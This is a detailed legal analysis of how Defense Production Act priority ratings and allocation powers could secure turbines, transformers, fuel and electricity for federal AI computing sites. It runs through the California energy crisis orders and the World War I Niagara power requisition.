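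The bill would also allow certain Title I powers to be used only to address a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on Title I priorities generally, but the bill's wording supports a narrower interpretation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, places the condition in the subsection that limits federal control over the "general distribution of any material in the civilian market".

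On that narrower interpretation, the government could still give a weapons laboratory priority for a few turbines without a declared emergency. It would need one to decide how manufacturers distributed turbines across the whole civilian market. That control could last up to a year, with one extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress.

Even the stricter interpretation might not restrain this administration much. The President can declare a national emergency himself, and the energy emergency he declared in January 2025 might satisfy the condition for as long as he keeps it in effect. He would still have to show that he was using Title I to address that emergency, which would be easier for a new power plant than for the computers it supplied.

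Other parts of the bill would strengthen Title I by raising the fine for willfully disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000 and letting agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up Title I purchases of critical technologies.

The bill could also pass as part of the annual defense bill. Davidson proposed this in June 2026 in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defense bill in July, but by late October the Senate had not brought its own version to the floor. The short extensions since 2025 have not changed the substance of Title I, so its existing definition and broad "necessary or appropriate" standard would govern any rating issued under them.

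## Priority ratings for turbines, transformers and other equipment

After a project is found to promote national defense, an authorized buyer must still place a rated order to get priority for a turbine. A rated order is a purchase order with a priority rating written on it. If the supplier cannot meet all its delivery dates, it must fill the rated order before the unrated ones. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 through 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by Haynes Boone.

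A buyer seeking priority for turbines, transformers or switchgear follows the Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700). The Department of Energy's *Energy Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2011) created a separate system for energy (10 CFR part 217). A federal site would use that system if it also needed priority for the gas its turbines burn.

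The Interior Department gained authority over energy in September 2026. Its *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule due to take effect on December 4, adopts the Energy Department's procedures with minor edits.

### What a rated order contains

Under Commerce's rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces as they stood in May 2025, every rated order needs:

- a priority rating
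- a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count)
- the signature of someone authorized to sign rated orders
- a statement certifying the order for national defense use and telling the supplier to follow the rules

The eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* lists a further change to part 700 in July 2026, so a buyer should check these details against the current text. Energy orders have the same four elements, but their statement cites part 217 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019).

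The first two letters of the rating, DO or DX, give the order's rank. The rest identifies the program, such as A1 for defense aircraft, and does not affect rank. All DO orders rank equally with one another and above unrated orders. DX orders are for programs of the highest national priority and rank above both. Commerce can also send a company a directive, which can override even a DX order.

An agency can add a rating to an order it has already placed. If a federal site ordered a turbine without a rating and is 25th in the queue, the supplier must give the order priority from the day it receives the change.

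### Accepting or refusing an order

A supplier normally has to accept a rated order. It must reply within 15 working days to a DO order and within 10 to a DX order, and must give reasons if it refuses. For emergency preparedness orders, the deadline can be as short as 6 hours if a disaster has struck, or 12 hours if one is imminent. An AI campus planned over years would have trouble qualifying for these shorter deadlines.

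A supplier cannot refuse a rated order because its order book is full if the other orders are unrated or rank lower. If it still could not make the turbine by the requested date after moving those orders, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It must do the same if a new DO order would delay a DO or DX order it has already accepted. For example, if a manufacturer has promised its next two turbines to the Navy under DO ratings, a federal AI project with a DO rating has to wait behind them, but one with a DX rating could go first.

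The supplier may also refuse if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment
- it does not sell the item or perform the service
- it has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years
- the buyer makes the item itself and is not the U.S. government
- accepting would violate another Commerce rule or order under the same laws

A supplier that accepts an order and then falls behind must notify the buyer immediately, explain why and give a new date. Either side can ask for what the eCFR calls special priorities assistance. Commerce might then settle a conflict between two rated orders, speed up a delivery or help find another supplier.

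Willfully disobeying a rated order is a crime punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Interior's new rule likewise treats willful violations as a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). A large gas turbine costs far more than $10,000, so a reluctant manufacturer would have more reason to fear a court order than the fine.

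### Passing the rating down the supply chain

A turbine maker with a rated order must put the same rating on its own orders for the parts, materials and services it needs, and its suppliers must do the same with theirs, so that late blades, for example, don't delay the turbine. The Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) replaced "items" in this rule with "industrial resources", which also covers services and facilities. Companies can leave the rating off purchases below $125,000 or half the federal threshold for simplified purchasing, whichever is greater, if the purchases would arrive on time without it.

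Ratings can delay buyers who have no dealings with the federal project's supplier. Suppose one foundry casts blades for two turbine makers, and only the first has a rated federal order. If the foundry cannot fill both makers' orders on time, it must make the rated blades first. A private data center expecting a turbine from the second maker may then wait longer.

Suppliers may also have to use their own stock. If a transformer maker cannot buy core steel in time for a rated order, it must use steel from its inventory. It can then replace that steel with a DO order placed within 90 days.

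Priority ratings do not cover everything a power project needs. Buyers need specific permission from the Commerce Department to use them for copper raw materials, sand, gravel or crushed stone, so a copper shortage could still delay a rated transformer order. Manufacturers also need specific authority to use ratings for production equipment, so a turbine maker with a federal order cannot automatically get new machine tools ahead of other buyers to expand its factory.

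Title I of the Defense Production Act cannot compel a factory in another country to fill a priority order. This matters most for transformers and other grid equipment. ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* reports that the White House has cited dependence on imports of this equipment as a weakness.

### Who can place ratings for Energy Department sites

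The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), internal order 544.1B, approved on August 5, governs ratings for the department's laboratories and other sites. Most offices must send a request through their head of contracting to the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). CESER checks, where feasible, whether the rating could conflict with another federal program. If CESER approves the request and the department's General Counsel agrees, the head of contracting can rate the purchase or authorize a contractor to do so.

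The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, has its own process. When it authorizes work by the contractors that run its laboratories and weapons plants, it tells them which projects qualify for a rating, and they can then place rated orders themselves. So a weapons computing project at Los Alamos could get a rating for a transformer without CESER's approval, unless the project needed a new national defense finding from the department.

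DX ratings are harder to get than DO ratings. NNSA can use them only for programs that the Defense Department has made eligible, and CESER keeps a separate list for the rest of the Energy Department. A new science project would probably have to start with a DO rating.

When several programs pay for a single item that cannot usefully be divided, such as a gas turbine, the order gives it the highest rating that applies to any of them. If a DX-rated weapons program and a civilian science program shared the cost of a turbine, the DX rating could cover the whole machine. A small weapons program still could not use its rating to get a large fleet of turbines, because Commerce's rules forbid using a rating to get more than the rated work needs.

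A private developer on Energy Department land cannot rate its purchases unless it has received a rated order or has permission under the rules, usually from a federal agency. The department also reviews applications that involve building or altering privately owned facilities. If the developer and a laboratory bought eight turbines together, three for federal work and five for commercial tenants, they could list all eight on one purchase order, but the manufacturer would have to give priority only to the three rated ones.

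### A queue of thirty turbines

An invented example shows how a rating affects private buyers. A factory makes ten identical turbines a year, one every 1.2 months. Private data centers have bought the next 30, or three years of output. A federal site then places a DO order for three turbines, needed by the end of the first year.

The manufacturer can deliver the first seven private turbines on schedule and give the federal site the eighth, ninth and tenth. The private buyer who expected the eighth turbine now gets the eleventh, and every later buyer moves back three places too. The remaining 23 private turbines each arrive 3.6 months late, the last after 39.6 months instead of 36.

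Fewer private buyers lose time if the federal site can wait longer:

| Federal site needs its three turbines by | Private turbines delayed | Delay for each |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 23 | 3.6 months |
| End of year 2 | 13 | 3.6 months |
| End of year 3 | 3 | 3.6 months |
| Month 40 | 0 | None |

Each additional rated turbine in the federal order adds 1.2 months to the wait of every buyer behind it. If the site ordered ten turbines for the first year, it would take that year's entire output and delay all 30 private turbines by a year.

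The manufacturer could also give the three displaced buyers the last three turbines in the new queue and keep everyone else on schedule. Only three turbines would then be late, but each would be 27.6 months late. The rating rules do not rank unrated customers against one another, so their contracts and ordinary commercial law would determine who waits. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, generally requires a seller in this position to divide its output in a "fair and reasonable" way, so spreading the delay would be easier to defend than concentrating it on three buyers.

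The federal order changes only the sequence of deliveries and does not cancel any private contract. The manufacturer still owes all 30 private turbines, and the buyers still owe the agreed price. A buyer could cancel only if its contract or commercial law allowed it after a long enough delay. Even a short delay can be expensive, since a finished data center with no other source of power earns nothing during the delay.

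More production would shorten the delays. If the factory could make eleven turbines a year from the start, it would finish all 33 in the original three years. The buyers just behind the federal order would still wait about two months longer than planned, but the delay would shrink for later buyers, and the last one would get its turbine on time.

Real factories have less flexibility because they build several models and adapt some to the buyer. If a supplier cannot otherwise meet a rated order's delivery date, the rules require it to divert a half-built turbine, or even one that is ready to ship. But a diverted turbine is useful only if it suits the federal site.

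### What a rating cannot do

The government can use a priority rating only with a purchase contract. It must either buy a turbine itself or authorize someone else to buy one with a rating. Levin notes that the contract can be between two private companies, such as a prime contractor and its subcontractor. A company building a power plant for a federal campus could therefore use a rating if an agency authorized it to.

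The buyer may not demand delivery earlier than it needs the equipment. If a site will not be ready to install a turbine until 2029, a rated order for delivery in 2027 would break the rules. But officials could adopt an ambitious construction schedule, and the manufacturer would struggle to prove that the delivery date was too early.

A supplier can refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular price and terms, but it cannot charge more than it does for comparable unrated orders. The supplier therefore loses little by selling to the government first.

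Private buyers who have to wait get no payment from the government under these rules, and would probably lose if they sued for a taking of property. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that had contracted to buy steel before the government took the mill's entire output during the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had frustrated the company's contract without taking it. A data center whose turbine was only delayed by a few months would have an even weaker claim.

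A rating also does not let the government take a turbine that a private buyer has already received and put to use. Suppliers must fill rated orders, but a data center that runs a turbine for itself could refuse one because it does not supply turbines. A company that trades in turbines would have a harder time refusing. For example, a developer that had resold two turbines in the past two years and had three more in storage might have to accept a rated order for two of the stored turbines.

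### Suppliers that deliver late

In the example, the buyers of the 23 late turbines might seek damages from the manufacturer. Section 707 of the Act, as quoted by Haynes Boone, protects the manufacturer from liability for "any act or failure to act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. Without that protection, a manufacturer that obeyed the rating to avoid prosecution could still be sued for the late deliveries.

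The leading case is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 1976. In the 1960s, Eastern ordered about 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. The Vietnam War then increased military demand for engines and other parts, and most of the jets arrived late. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

McDonnell Douglas argued that the government had pressed it and its suppliers to put military work first. Officials had often done this informally, without issuing priority orders. The appeals court held that section 707 could protect the manufacturer from liability for delays caused by informal requests or formal orders. It also held that a contract clause excusing delays from government priorities applied even if the manufacturer could have foreseen them. The court threw out the award and ordered a new trial.

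A turbine maker should be cautious about relying on the part of the ruling that covers informal requests. Section 707 refers to compliance with a "rule, regulation, or order", and a court outside the Fifth Circuit could decide that a phone call from an official is none of these. If the White House asked a manufacturer to move a federal AI project up the queue, the manufacturer would be much safer with a written rating.

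The protection also covers only the delay that results from obeying the order. If the factory delivered a turbine six months late and the federal order caused 3.6 months of the delay, the factory would need another excuse for the remaining 2.4. Keeping a copy of its production schedule from before the order would help it show how much of the delay the order caused.

Section 707 does not make the government reimburse a supplier for its losses. The Supreme Court described the section as providing immunity, not indemnity, in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about companies that had made Agent Orange for the military.

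A private data center may have less legal protection than its turbine supplier. If the supplier delayed a turbine to comply with a federal order, and the data center then could not deliver computing capacity it had promised to customers, the data center would not itself have been obeying the order. It could argue that its failure resulted "indirectly" from the supplier's compliance, but a clause in its customer contracts excusing delays caused by government action would be a more reliable defense.

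### Title III offers money instead of priority

A priority rating gets one buyer a turbine sooner by making others wait, while Title III money can increase the supply. The government can use section 303 to make purchases, pay subsidies and install equipment in private factories, according to Levin. If federal money helped the factory in the example add three turbines a year, the factory could eventually supply the federal site without delaying other buyers. But the site would have to wait for the new capacity, and the funding alone would not give its order priority.

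On April 20, 2026, President Trump issued several determinations under section 303. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* describes three that deal with electricity:

- Grid equipment, including transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the steel for transformer cores
- Coal supply and power plants, including work to extend the plants' lives, which the administration justified partly by the energy needs of AI
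- Large-scale energy infrastructure, including engineering, land, permits, early financing and manufacturing

Other determinations cover natural gas and petroleum. Each of the three electricity determinations finds that the resources are essential to national defense, that industry will not provide them in time without help, and that section 303 is the most practical way to get them. These determinations do not require any company to do anything.

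The three determinations also waive some of the Act's requirements, citing the national energy emergency. Normally, Congress must authorize Title III actions that total more than $50 million under one determination, and the agency must give the relevant committees 30 days' notice. The President can waive those requirements during a national emergency.

The determinations did not name any projects or set aside any money, but Congress had already provided $1 billion in the budget law of July 2025, available until September 30, 2027. Budget records in OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* show that the White House budget office moved $500 million of this to the Energy Department and later raised the amount to $910 million. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the projects announced by October 22:

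| Project | Federal money announced |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal plants in various states | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Transmission upgrades for Appalachian Power in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Expansion of a Delek oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | No amount given |

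The four amounts total at most $592 million, with 84% for coal and 8% for electricity transmission. The Appalachian Power work should add about 290 MW of transmission capacity over two years. None of these projects expands a turbine or transformer factory, even though the grid determination called the supply of such grid equipment "dangerously limited", according to ENR. So far, the spending has done little to shorten the wait for turbines or transformers.

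### Ratings for grid equipment in 2025 and 2026

The April 2026 determinations and the projects that followed used Title III, so they did not move any buyer ahead in the queue for a transformer or turbine. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used priority ratings after the 2017 hurricanes, some of them to restore electrical systems. Those ratings are a clearer example of Title I applied to the grid.

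Agencies may have placed priority ratings on orders for grid equipment in 2025 and 2026 without announcing them. A rated order for a transformer at a weapons site is a routine purchase and unlikely to be reported in the news. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order requires the National Nuclear Security Administration to report the number and value of its DO- and DX-rated orders each year, with figures for each site. Those figures would not show how many of the orders were for turbines or transformers.

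The same order suggests that the department wants its contractors to use ratings more readily. It lists "proactive communication" of rating authority to the companies that run the department's sites among its purposes, and it requires NNSA to identify rating requirements early. If a laboratory planning a new power supply used a rating early, the manufacturer would have more time to rearrange its schedule, and fewer private buyers might have to wait.

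## Allocating electricity and fuel to chosen users

Title I's other power, allocation, goes further than a priority rating because it lets the government decide how much of a scarce good goes to each use or user, including users with no contract for it. For example, the government could make a fuel supplier reserve diesel for a federal laboratory that had not yet ordered any, or limit how much a private data center could burn.

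When Congress passed the Act in 1950, a House committee described the power broadly, expecting orders that would stop or reduce the production of an item, ban certain uses of a material, and keep companies from building up excessive inventories. *Legal Authorities Available to the President to Respond to a Severe Energy* (1982), a Department of Justice memorandum written for Congress, quotes this description. The memorandum deals with oil shortages, but much of its reasoning also applies to other forms of energy.

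Energy officials have treated allocation as a last resort. The Department of Energy had never used its allocation authority when it issued its rules in 2011. The department still describes any request for an allocation as "extraordinary" in its August 2026 internal order and requires senior leaders to take part in the decision.

### Set-asides, directives and allotments

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Energy Priorities and Allocations System* provides for three forms of allocation order. The examples in this table are invented, and those for electricity assume that Title I covers it:

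| Form | What it does | Electricity example | Fuel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a company reserve goods, services or capacity for rated orders it has yet to receive | A plant owner reserves 200 MW for a federal site | A fuel terminal reserves 100,000 gallons of diesel for a laboratory's generators |
| Directive | Makes a person take, or refrain from, a particular action | A utility delivers 200 MW to a weapons laboratory instead of a private data center | A gas supplier sends a data center's gas to a power plant serving a military base |
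| Allotment | Sets the most that a specific use may consume | Commercial AI training in one region may use up to 500 MW | Private data centers may burn up to 50,000 gallons of diesel a week |

A set-aside only reserves the supply. The federal site must still place a rated order and pay for what it receives. An allotment limits consumption but does not assign the saved electricity or fuel to anyone, so officials would have to combine it with a directive or a rated order to supply a chosen user. A directive is the most powerful form of allocation because it can name both the user who loses supply and the user who gains it. It also overrides every rated order.

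A company that receives an allocation order must obey it as far as it can and explain any part it cannot carry out. It may not raise its prices or change its terms because of the order. Each order needs the Energy Secretary's signature and fixed start and end dates. The Department of Energy must prepare a plan that describes the shortage, names the suppliers affected and assesses the effect on the civilian market.

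The Department can allocate supplies only if it concludes that rated orders would not secure enough for national defense, or that using them would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. A weapons laboratory short of electricity would therefore normally try a rated supply contract first. Separate rules in the eCFR already provide for priority ratings on the Defense Department's delivery orders for oil products. *Allocation Actions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the same conditions for allocating turbines and other industrial goods under the Commerce Department's system.

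The rules also require the Department to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. If three gas companies sell 50, 30 and 20 units a day and a federal site needs 10, the Department could ask them for 5, 3 and 2. This rule protects companies that sell energy, but it gives little help to a data center that has to bear the whole cut as a consumer.

The ban on using allocation "to ration materials or services at the retail level" would help a data center more. Data centers that buy from a local utility are retail customers, so an allotment for their grid power would seem to break this rule. The rules do not define "retail", so the government could answer that the ban covers only shops and households. But the word has a settled meaning in electricity law that includes very large users. The ban is in the rules, not the Act, so the Department could amend it, normally after at least 30 days of public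 comment.

### When defense needs disrupt civilian supply

Section 101(b) of the Act limits how far the President can go beyond supplying defense programs. He may not control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense.
- Defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

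Congress added this limit in 1953, when nickel was scarce. Military, atomic energy and stockpiling programs were expected to take more than half of that year's supply, according to a House report quoted by the Department of Justice. The government needed a fair way to divide the rest among civilian users.

Suppose a region has 100 units of fuel a day. The military normally uses 10 and civilians use 90, but in a crisis the military needs 60. The President can use section 101(a) to get the military its 60 units without making the section 101(b) findings. He must make those findings to divide the remaining 40 among hospitals, factories and data centers.

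*After the EPAA* (1981), a law article about oil allocation, similarly distinguishes supplying defense programs from relieving the civilian hardship that results. (The EPAA was a separate oil allocation law that expired in 1981.) On this view, an order setting an electricity limit for every data center in PJM's region would control the general distribution of electricity, but an order to supply 50 MW to a weapons laboratory would not, even if one private data center lost 50 MW as a result. A series of directives aimed at the largest private sites would be harder to classify, and a court would probably look at their combined effect on the market.

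The findings would also be hard to make for a single AI project. Demand from a 500 MW federal site would equal about 0.3% of PJM's forecast summer peak, so it could hardly disrupt the normal distribution of electricity across the region. The government would have a better argument in a small area where power lines were already full.

Under the Energy Department's rules, the Secretary must put the section 101(b) findings in writing and send them to the President for approval through the National Security Advisor. In 1982 the Act required any civilian allocation to give businesses a fair share based on their past supply, with an allowance for new companies. Congress later narrowed that protection to small businesses, so the large companies that run most AI data centers could not rely on it.

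It is less clear whether the President can set the price of what he allocates. Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act lets him allocate "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, which could include a price. But Congress let the Act's general price controls expire in 1953. The Justice Department thought a court might therefore reject mandatory price controls, though a rule against charging different buyers different prices would be easier to defend.

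### The ban on gasoline rationing

In 1980 Congress added a limit on gasoline rationing. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* provides that nothing in the Act authorizes the President to ration gasoline "among classes of end-users" without Congress's approval. The Justice Department concluded that this approval would require a new law. The President could still direct gasoline to a military program but could not use the Act to give farmers one ration and commuters another.

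The ban does not mention diesel, natural gas or electricity, but that omission is weak evidence that the President may ration them among final users. The argument for such a power is that Congress would have had no reason to forbid gasoline rationing if the Act did not otherwise allow it. However, Congress wrote the ban as a rule about how to interpret the Act, which suggests that it was settling a doubt about one politically sensitive fuel.

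### Maximizing energy supplies

Section 101(c) gives the President a separate power to prioritize or allocate supplies "in order to maximize domestic energy supplies". Congress added it in 1975, after energy companies struggled to get pipe, pumps, drilling rigs and mine roof bolts. Because the section applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, the President does not need to show a national defense purpose or make the section 101(b) findings.

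The President must find that the supplies are scarce, critical and essential for producing, refining, transporting or conserving energy, or for building and maintaining energy facilities. He must also find that this work cannot reasonably be done without using this authority. Companies can request these findings for their own energy projects under the Energy Department's procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Materials Allocation and Priority Performance Under Contracts or Orders to Maximize Domestic Energy Supplies*.

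The power clearly suits a scarce transformer that would allow a finished power plant to start operating. It is less clearly suited to moving electricity from one consumer to another. If the government takes 100 MW from a private data center and gives it to a federal one, the country has no more energy than before. The Justice Department concluded in 1982 that Congress had meant to increase the supply of energy, "not to distribute existing energy supplies".

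The department accepted that there could be exceptions in which redirecting energy would produce more of it. The government might send oil to a power plant to generate more electricity, or fuel to a drilling rig. It might even favor users who adopt strict conservation measures, because their savings would make supplies last longer.

Efficiency could provide another exception. Suppose a private data center runs an older gas turbine that uses 10 units of gas to make one unit of electricity, while a modern plant nearby has spare capacity and needs only 6.5. The gas that makes 100 MWh at the data center would make about 154 MWh at the modern plant. The government could plausibly argue that moving the gas to the modern plant would increase the electricity supply, but it would need another reason to give the resulting electricity to a federal AI project.

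An AI project would rarely meet the test by itself. Supplying electricity to a plant that enriches uranium for reactors helps produce more energy fairly directly, but the connection is much weaker for an AI model that might design a better reactor in ten years. The AI project's developers would also have to show that the work could not reasonably be done without an allocation.

In 1982, section 101(c) covered "materials and equipment", and the Justice Department doubted that the President could use it to make a pipeline transport oil. Congress has since widened the section to include services (*Priority in contracts and orders*, U.S. Code), which largely removes that doubt. The section's purpose is still to maximize energy supplies, so the change does not give the President a general power to choose among consumers.

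### Whether Title I covers electricity

The main allocation power, in section 101(a), covers "materials, services, and facilities" but does not mention electricity. Executive Order 13603 gives the Energy Secretary authority over "all forms of energy", which it defines to include electricity and its production, use, control and distribution. But the order cannot widen the Act, so whether the power covers electricity depends on the Act's terms.

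The Act defines materials to include commodities, products and "items of supply". Electricity fits these words reasonably well because companies produce it, measure it and sell it by the unit. But it cannot easily be stored or set aside like steel, and courts have disagreed about whether it counts as "goods" in commercial law. The Energy Department's rules add oil and gas to the definition by name, but not electricity.

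Section 106, which Congress added in 1980, designates energy as a "strategic and critical material" for the purposes of the Act and refers to electricity as a form of energy. But the same section provides that the designation gives the President no new authority over "the mandatory allocation or pricing" of any fuel or electricity.

The government therefore cannot claim that section 106 created a power to allocate electricity, but it can cite the section as evidence that Congress already considered energy a material. The Justice Department made this argument for petroleum in 1982, but it could also cite a 1950 House report that mentioned petroleum by name.

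The Act's authority over services might also cover the delivery of electricity. The Act defines a service as any effort needed for, among other things, the delivery or use of an industrial resource, or "other national defense programs and activities". Carrying power to a weapons laboratory could qualify as an effort needed for a defense program. It is harder to cover as delivery of an industrial resource, because the Energy Department's rules exclude energy from "industrial resources".

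The government might avoid the question of whether electricity is a material by allocating facilities, which include most buildings and structures. A directive could reserve part of a power plant's capacity for defense. A private data center is also a facility, and the rules let the Department prohibit the use of selected facilities. Ordering a data center to stop computing for a few hours would be far more intrusive than an order to a utility, and a long shutdown would expose the government to a claim for compensation.

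The terms "materials", "services" and "facilities" together probably cover electricity. A court would find it odd to let the President allocate the gas, the power plant and the work of delivering the power, but not the power itself. It is harder to say how Title I fits with the laws written specifically for electricity.

### Title I beside the Federal Power Act and state law

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act requires a war or an emergency, and the Michigan ruling defined an emergency narrowly. Title I requires only that the President consider an allocation necessary or appropriate for national defense. If the Secretary could use Title I whenever section 202(c) was unavailable, the limits in the Federal Power Act would restrict the Secretary much less. When two statutes conflict, courts often apply the more specific one, which here is the Federal Power Act.

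The government could reply that the two laws do not conflict. Title I requires a defense purpose and section 202(c) does not, and courts normally try to give effect to both statutes when they overlap. Congress also passed Title I 15 years after section 202(c) without exempting electricity. This reply would be convincing for a weapons laboratory about to lose power, but much less so for a general AI program, where a court might see Title I as a way around the Michigan ruling.

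State control of retail service is probably a smaller obstacle under Title I than under section 202(c). The Federal Power Act's division between wholesale and retail sales limits federal powers under that Act but does not directly limit powers under a separate statute. A valid Title I order would override conflicting state law, and section 707 would protect the utility from damages if complying meant breaking a promise to serve a private data center. The data center could still argue that "materials" and "services" are too general to show that Congress meant to displace the states' traditional control of retail electricity service.

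Title I applies more clearly to city-owned utilities than section 202(c) does, because the Act's definition of "person" includes state and local governments. If a court exempted Orlando's utility from section 202(c) orders, the government might still be able to use Title I to order it to supply a defense site.

### The California crisis of 2000 and 2001

The federal government used both statutes in California during the winter of 2000–2001. California had opened its wholesale electricity market to competition while freezing the retail rates of its largest utilities. When wholesale prices rose sharply in 2000, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison had to buy power for much more than they could charge for it. As their debts grew, suppliers began to doubt that the utilities would pay them.

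On December 14, 2000, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson used section 202(c) to make generators and power marketers, which buy and resell electricity, offer power to the state's grid operator. According to the Department of Energy's *Order Pursuant to Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2001), he extended or changed that order on December 20, December 27 and January 5. He issued another order on January 11. His successor, Spencer Abraham, extended the requirement for the last time on January 23, and it ended on February 7 after 55 days.

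The orders let the grid operator call on suppliers when it could not buy enough power in the market. They set no fixed number of megawatts. Each supplier had to offer any power it did not need for its own firm customers, but did not have to cut off those customers to serve others. Northern California still had rolling blackouts on January 17 and 18, while the orders were in force.

A gas shortage threatened to worsen the electricity crisis because PG&E also supplied gas for home heating and power plants. The company wrote to Governor Gray Davis on January 9 and President Clinton on January 12 to ask for help. Both letters are printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *The California Energy Crisis and Use of the Defense Production Act* (2001). Davis then asked Clinton for a federal order under the Natural Gas Policy Act of 1978. He said the state's options were limited because more than 80%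 of its gas came from outside California, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *California Gov. Davis wants emergency gas order*.

On January 19, his last full day in office, Clinton found that central and northern California faced a natural gas emergency. Richardson ordered 27 companies to keep supplying PG&E, after the utility reported that six had stopped deliveries or were threatening to. The order covered companies that had supplied PG&E in the previous 30 days, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *In final act, Richardson orders gas for PG&E* (2001). The order was due to expire at 3 a.m. on January 24, but Abraham extended it to February 7 as well, for a total of 19 days.

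The gas order relied on both the Natural Gas Policy Act and the Defense Production Act, which makes it less certain as a precedent for Title I. Its stated purpose was to protect high-priority uses such as home heating and electricity generation. Sending gas to power plants resembles one of the exceptions the Justice Department described in 1982, because the plants turn the fuel into electricity. Heating homes fits less easily with the purpose of maximizing energy supplies.

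The Energy Department apparently did not consider the gas order an allocation, since it said in 2011 that it had never used its allocation authority. The order was closer to priority performance of contracts, because it kept gas flowing from companies that already dealt with PG&E and did not assign gas to a new user.

Neither law provided federal money to pay the suppliers. PG&E had to pay for the gas, and the grid operator had to recover the cost of emergency power from utilities that were running out of cash. In January, California's Department of Water Resources began buying electricity for the utilities' customers, which moved some of the cost to the state and later to ratepayers. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on April 6, two months after the orders ended. The suppliers therefore had reason to fear late payment, and the orders made them bear some of that risk.

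CBS News reported that Loretta Lynch, the head of California's utility commission, accused the suppliers of "taking advantage of the situation". The same report quoted a warning that industrial customers would lose gas before households, a ranking that the federal order did not set.

### The objections in the Senate

Senator Phil Gramm's Banking Committee held a hearing on the gas orders on February 9, 2001, two days after they ended. *Hearing Set on California Energy Crisis and Use of Defense Production Act* quotes Gramm asking beforehand whether the crisis was "truly an emergency" that justified such sweeping powers. At a later hearing, senators again discussed whether the government had misused the Act. According to the Senate Banking Committee, both administrations had cited the threat of blackouts at military bases.

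The objection has some force because the immediate problem was a utility with poor credit, not a military program that had outbid civilians for gas. In June 2001, the Energy Department testified to the House Financial Services Committee that the frozen retail rates were one cause of the crisis. A Senate committee had warned in 1952 that the Act "should not be used to accomplish purposes, however meritorious," unrelated to national defense.

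The threat to military bases connected the orders to defense, but it would more naturally have supported an order for the gas needed to keep those bases running, and these orders helped PG&E's customers across central and northern California. Courts do not appear to have ruled on whether the Defense Production Act alone would have justified orders that broad, and suppliers had little time to challenge them before they expired.

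A federal AI project could cite the California orders to show that the government can make energy companies keep supplying a buyer they no longer trust. This precedent would help a project that already had a supply contract and whose gas company was about to stop deliveries. It would be less useful to a project that wanted gas a private data center had already bought. The orders preserved existing supplies for the public and made surplus power available to the grid, but they did not take energy from a named private consumer to serve a new government user.

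## How power and generating equipment were allocated in the two world wars

The California orders kept existing suppliers selling to the public, but federal officials went much further in the two world wars. They cut off a paper mill to give war plants its power, closed most eastern factories for several days to save coal, and controlled the order in which manufacturers shipped turbines and transformers. These actions are the closest precedents for taking electricity or equipment from a private data center, although several of the laws behind them have expired.

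### The Niagara requisition

The War Department took control of the output of a private company, the Niagara Falls Power Company, to address the wartime power shortage around Niagara Falls. The company owned a canal above the falls, from which it could divert 10,000 cubic feet of water a second, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931). The International Paper Company held a right by conveyance and lease to 730 cubic feet a second from the same canal, about 7% of the flow. New York law treated that right as real estate.

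On December 28, 1917, the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity that the power company could produce with the canal's water. He acted in the President's name and promised "fair and just compensation". At the same time, he agreed not to take delivery if the company sold the power to listed businesses in stated amounts. In return, the company gave up its claim to compensation as long as it could carry on its business. The requisition thus let the War Department choose the company's customers without having to use or buy the electricity itself.

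The paper company was not on the list. The next day, the Secretary's representative told the power company that the requisition covered all the water in the canal and that he meant to cut off the paper mill, "and thereby increase your productive capacity". The department gave the mill time to use up its stock, and the water stopped on February 7, 1918. The mill got its water back at midnight on November 30, almost three weeks after the armistice. The Court of Claims found that the shutdown had cost the company $304,685.36 in direct overhead, or roughly $1,000 a day.

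The diversion worked because the mill and the power company's generators drew on the same canal. Water the mill did not use could go straight to the turbines, so officials did not have to arrange a way to deliver it, as they would for electricity freed at a distant site.

### What the government had to pay for

The paper company sued for compensation and lost in the Court of Claims. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in January 1931, almost 13 years after the mill lost its water.

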